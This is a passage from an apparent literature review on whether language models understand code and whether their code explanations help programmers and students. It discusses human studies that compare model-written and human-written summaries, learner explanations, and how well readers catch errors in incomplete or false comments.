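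The other view is that it matters how a model arrives at its answers. A program that looked up each function in a huge table of descriptions could perfectly describe every function in the table, but few people would say that it understood anything. Khatib and colleagues lean towards this view. They argue that language models don't inherently understand code because they predict likely text from learned patterns, and they therefore describe their own work as a study of summarisation.

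They also make the weaker claim that nobody knows whether models understand code, which their argument supports better. Models are trained to predict the next word, but that doesn't settle what they have to compute to do it well. To predict the next word of a correct explanation of an unfamiliar function, a model may have to work out what the function does.

The lookup table is a problem for the first view, which equates understanding with good behaviour, only if the tests stay within the table. GPT-4's summary of the original `get_min` was faultless, and someone who held this view might have stopped testing there. Editing the function revealed that the good behaviour was narrower than it had seemed. A defender of the view can accept this and ask for wider tests, with new programs, false names and unexpected edits.

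How much the two sides disagree depends on whether any test result could change the sceptic's mind. If the sceptic doubts that models understand code because they describe what it was meant to do instead of what it does, that doubt should shrink as models stop doing this, and GPT-5.2's results are a reason to doubt less. If no behaviour would be enough, better benchmarks can't resolve the dispute. Resolving it would take evidence about what happens inside the model and some agreement on which internal processes count as understanding.

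## Whether explanations help people understand code

A description can be true, complete and good enough to rebuild a program from, and still be of little use to a reader. The most direct way to test whether a description helps is to give people code with the description and see how well they can work with the code.

In a typical experiment, each participant sees several functions, each randomly assigned a human-written description, a model-written one or none. Participants then answer questions, find a planted bug or modify the code, and the researcher records their accuracy and time. For `get_min`, a question might be what happens if a caller adds 1 to the result when the heap is empty. Because each participant works under more than one of these conditions, a strong programmer raises the scores for each condition about equally.

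Comparing model-written descriptions of code with human-written ones shows whether a model could replace the person who writes the documentation. Undocumented code is very common, however, and an experiment can show whether it is worth generating descriptions for it only if some participants work without any. Few experiments include such a group.

### Human-written and machine-written summaries

Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization*, knew of no earlier experiment that had measured how automatic summaries affect comprehension. They recruited 45 people, 35 of them undergraduates and 10 either graduate students or developers with less than five years' experience. Each participant saw 10 Java methods from a pool of 50. Each method came with either its developer's comment or a summary by a neural network trained on Funcom, along with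 summaries of the methods it called.

For each method, participants answered three open questions, such as what a certain change would do or how to tell that the method had run correctly. Four graders marked the answers from 1 to 5. After the researchers removed blank and irrelevant answers, 1,100 remained.

Answers averaged 3.52 with human-written summaries and 3.40 with machine-written ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.029) but small, equivalent to one extra point for every eight answers. The time participants took didn't differ significantly.

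Participants also rated how helpful each summary was. Their ratings did not clearly differ between the two kinds, and had almost no correlation with the marks for their answers (Spearman −0.02). This is a problem for the many studies that rely on ratings, although the calculation could hide a real relationship, because people may value a summary most when a method is hard, which is also when they make the most mistakes.

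BLEU and ROUGE did little better, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.15. The paper's abstract reports no correlation, while its results section reports a very weak but significant one. The correlations apparently reached significance because the analysis treated several hundred answers as independent, although they concern only about 50 machine-written summaries. With 50 data points, a correlation of 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

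In another part of the experiment, participants wrote a missing method for a Java class, and a program tested their code. The type of summary had no significant effect on the test results, but it seemed to influence how people approached the task. One class stored the connections of a graph in a table called `adjMatrix`, which the machine-written summaries didn't mention. Only 20% of the participants with those summaries used the table, compared with 75% of those with human-written ones. Another task involved a method of more than 100 lines, and nobody's code for it passed any tests.

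The neural network is far behind today's models. For a method that the developer described as sorting a range of numbers in ascending order, it produced "sorts the receiver according to the order of the order by the". It is surprising that human-written summaries helped only a little more than these, but some of the developers' comments were poor too (one says only "begin UML doc"), and participants could always read the code itself. Because every group got summaries, the experiment can't show whether either kind helped at all.

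### Results with newer models

*COMCAT* (Grandel, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite result with ChatGPT-3.5. Its system splits a C or C++ file into pieces such as functions, loops and variable declarations. A small classifier picks one of four types of comment for each piece, and ChatGPT fills in a template for that type. The researchers chose the four types by asking 24 developers which comments helped them understand code.

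Thirty other people, half students and half professionals, worked on pieces of code 15 to 50 lines long. Each piece had either COMCAT's comments or the original ones from GitHub. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Original comments | COMCAT's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 72.4 | 86.5 |
| Writing a short function that uses the code | 66.7 | 82.2 |
| Fixing a one-line bug | 75.6 | 75.6 |
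| All tasks | 71.9 | 83.9 |

Of the 30 participants, 25 did better with COMCAT's comments. The gain was statistically significant for answering questions but not for writing code (p = 0.097), which had far fewer answers.

This experiment therefore did not find the same advantage for human-written summaries, though the two comparisons differ in more than the model. COMCAT puts comments throughout a file, whereas programmers usually comment sparsely, so its readers had more text to help them. The experiment shows that plentiful comments from a carefully guided model can be more useful than the comments in a typical project, but not that the model would write a better comment than a programmer for the same line.

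Grandel and colleagues suggest that the comments didn't help with debugging because they describe what the code does rather than what it is meant to do. For the faulty version of `get_min`, the comment "Return the last item in the list" would be accurate but give no hint that anything is wrong. "Return the smallest element" would help a programmer find the bug, but a check for factual consistency would score it lower because it doesn't match what the code does.

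How a tool presents an explanation can matter as much as its wording. *Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that explains code as soon as a model has written it. Short notes appear in the margin beside each block, and more detailed ones appear under the line that the programmer points to. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) reports that programmers were faster with Ivie than with a chatbot built into the editor, and answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65.0% with the chatbot. These were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would have given about 50%. Programmers could also ask the chatbot for explanations, but they had to know what to ask.

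The benefit may also depend on experience. The same review covers GILT, a tool by Nam and colleagues that explains highlighted code without requiring a prompt. People completed an average of 0.47 more subtasks with GILT than with a search engine. Professionals completed 0.57 more, while students showed no significant improvement. Perhaps the professionals knew better which parts of an explanation they needed. However, a significant result in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ.

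### Explanations for learners

Programming teachers use example explanations to show students how to read and describe code. *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3 could supply them. In a large first-year course, students explained three short C functions, each with a single loop. The researchers selected 27 of these explanations and had GPT-3 write another 27. Two weeks later, 954 students each rated four of the 54 explanations, chosen at random, on a scale from 1 to 5.

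| | Students' explanations | GPT-3's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.75 | 4.12 |
| Accurate summary of the code | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Average length in characters | 811 | 760 |

The differences in both ratings were significant but modest. In a random pair with one explanation of each kind, students would find GPT-3's easier to understand about 60% of the time and more accurate about 56% of the time.

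The selection method may have put the students' explanations at a disadvantage. For each function, the researchers took three from the shortest tenth, three from the longest tenth and three from the rest. So two-thirds of the students' explanations in the sample were unusually short or long, and raters disliked very short ones. The researchers didn't select GPT-3's explanations this way.

These are also only ratings, and Leinonen and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether students learned more from either kind. Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, came closer to measuring learning. They gave 971 first-year students short C programs, each with three explanations by GPT-4o. Some students saw three general explanations, all from the same prompt. Others saw one about what the code does, one about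 the underlying concept and one about the program's goal. Students then answered a multiple-choice question and an open question about recursion, in which a function calls itself. The table shows how many answered the open question correctly.

| Program | Three general explanations | Three with different emphases |
|---|---|---|
| `sumArray` | 40.2% | 47.9% |
| `randomizeString` | 57.7% | 65.8% |
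| `countChar` | 62.4% | 70.1% |

The gain was about 8 percentage points for every program, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.095). More than 87% of students in every group got the multiple-choice questions right, which left little room for improvement. Students also rated the two sets of explanations as about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have revealed the gain, if it is real. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much either set helped.

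Comparisons with experts are harder to find, probably because expert explanations take a lot of effort to write. *CodeAid* (2024), which presents a classroom programming assistant, notes that writing good explanations for many different pieces of code is a lot of work for instructors. Qiao and colleagues describe a study by Balse and colleagues that used teaching assistants instead. The assistants ranked six explanations of errors in students' code, five written by teaching assistants and one by a language model. The model's explanation was often among the top three, but if the rankings were random, it would be there half the time.

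The details of the model's explanations are more informative than the ranking. Of those explanations, 93% contained at least one correct statement, but 50% contained at least one incorrect one and 33% missed an error in the code. A student who needs the explanation may not be able to tell which statements to ignore, as an experienced assistant could.

### What a novice needs and what a maintainer needs

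Students' ratings show how much they valued detail. Leinonen and colleagues used a function called `LargestValue`, and GPT-3's lowest-rated explanation of it was "This code snippet returns the largest value in an array of integers." That is entirely true, but students gave it an average accuracy rating of 3.7. GPT-3's highest-rated explanation went through the loop step by step and got 4.5. Students apparently counted missing detail as inaccuracy, perhaps because the short sentence added little to the function's name.

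Instructors tend to have the opposite preference. In "Explain in Plain English" exercises, they usually give more credit for a short statement of purpose than for a line-by-line account, as the graders in Smith and Zilles's study did. A student who knows a function's purpose may still lose marks for writing the kind of explanation that students find most helpful.

Take two descriptions of `get_min`, both made up for illustration:

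- For a maintainer: "Return the smallest element, or None if the heap is empty."
- For a novice: "A heap keeps its smallest item at the front of the list. This function first checks whether the list is empty. If it is, there is nothing to return, so the result is None. Otherwise it returns the item at position 0, which is the smallest."

A maintainer who knows what a heap is would find the longer explanation tedious and would have more text to update whenever the code changed. A novice who reads only the short docstring may not see why returning position 0 gives the smallest element. Yet if the docstring is the reference, the longer explanation gets an unsmoothed BLEU score of 0, because the two texts share no run of three words.

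Using both texts as references wouldn't solve this problem, because BLEU would then give a high score to either style, including a tutorial in a docstring meant for experts. A benchmark needs separate references for separate readers, and the prompt has to tell the model who the reader is. Human raters need the same information, since a score for conciseness or understandability means little unless the rater knows who the text is for.

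Readers also differ in what they need from an explanation. Someone looking for a bug needs to know what the code is supposed to do, someone about to call a function needs to know what it actually does, and a business user may need neither. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), a marketing executive who had read an explanation of a sales model complained that there was no data or illustration to support the results. The explanation included the model's mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy that non-specialists find hard to interpret.

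### When the explanation is wrong or incomplete

Readers can't always detect faults in an explanation, and some rely on explanations too much. According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), some programmers check generated code only by asking the model to explain it. This is risky because a model that has misunderstood a task can still give a fluent account of what the code was meant to do.

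Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether comments help people find errors. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition holds, here a condition on a function's result. One function in the experiment returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. A correct assertion for it checks that the result is sorted, has no repeats, and contains only items found in both lists.

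The 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions, around half of which were wrong. Some assertions had no comment, and the others had one that was exact, too strict, incomplete or false. For example, an incomplete comment on the assertion about the two lists left out the condition that the result has no repeats.

People recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Comments made no significant difference overall. Even exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy, though they raised the average time per assertion from about 94 to 115 seconds.

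Incomplete comments were the most harmful. People were significantly less accurate with them than with exact comments, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5). They judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with an incomplete comment and 62.7% with no comment, although this difference may be due to chance. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so the evidence that incomplete comments reduce accuracy (p = 0.037) is not strong. If the effect is real, it may be because a careful reader can check a false statement but has nothing to check when information is missing.

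Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions that all had exact comments. In 31 of 50 cases, they read the description first and then looked at the code to confirm it. Someone who reads this way may see what the description has led them to expect. Participants who believed an assertion was wrong often worked through an example that would break it. This takes effort, and in the main experiment people spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Neither programming experience nor regular use of language models predicted who would judge correctly.

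The comments in this experiment described single assertions, and participants could also see the function and its docstring. A false docstring for a long, unfamiliar function might mislead people more, because it would be harder to check.

People may miss errors in a piece of work even when they read an accurate explanation of it. Virk and Liu showed marketing and sales professionals explanations of data analyses that a model had done in code. They didn't see the code, but the researchers had checked that the explanations described it faithfully. The researchers warned participants that the model often made mistakes, asked them to list any shortcomings and offered a bonus to those who did best.

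Participants still missed serious flaws. In one task, the model had to estimate how sales would change at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed the error. When the researchers divided a new set of explanations into clear steps, eight of nine noticed it. When they also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the extra technical detail was distracting. Most people also failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, a flaw that can be spotted without any knowledge of programming. The groups were too small for precise estimates, but even motivated readers missed plain errors in clear explanations.

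People can sometimes judge their own understanding of code well. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants who rated their comprehension of the code higher also tended to find each mutation faster. They had just spent time producing that code, alone or with a model. Judging whether someone else's description is complete is a different task, because the reader may not know what is missing.

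### Why such experiments are rare

Stapleton and colleagues give three reasons why few experiments test whether summaries help people understand code: qualified programmers are expensive, good comprehension tasks are hard to design, and reviewers usually accept a paper that only has people rate summaries. In the review by Qiao and colleagues, 26 studies measured people's opinions and only eight measured their performance. Students took part in 13 of the 31 studies and professionals in six.

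Code comprehension experiments also have no standard design. Wyrich and colleagues reviewed 40 years of them and found that each researcher designs and reports studies differently. This makes it hard to combine small experiments into a larger body of evidence. For example, Stapleton and colleagues graded answers from 1 to 5, while Grandel and colleagues marked them right or wrong, so readers can't directly compare the sizes of the two effects.

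Detecting a small effect requires many answers. If people answer 80% of questions correctly with one kind of description and 85% with another, a researcher needs about 900 independent answers for each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Asking each participant many questions reduces the number of people needed, but it also tires them. Kaufman and Murali stopped at ten assertions because people in a pilot study lost concentration after that.

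Short sessions also require short programs. Grandel and colleagues used only code that people could understand without opening other files, and the functions in Leinonen's study were each a few lines long. Programmers can often understand such code without a description, so these experiments may underestimate how much documentation helps in a large project. They may also underestimate the harm of a false description, because a summary of a short function is easier to check than a summary of code spread across many files.

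A model may be out of date by the time an experiment on it is finished. The experiment on assertions appeared in July 2026, but it used comments written by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Newer models probably write fewer false or incomplete comments. It is harder to predict whether readers would notice the remaining errors, because people who rarely find a mistake have less reason to keep checking.
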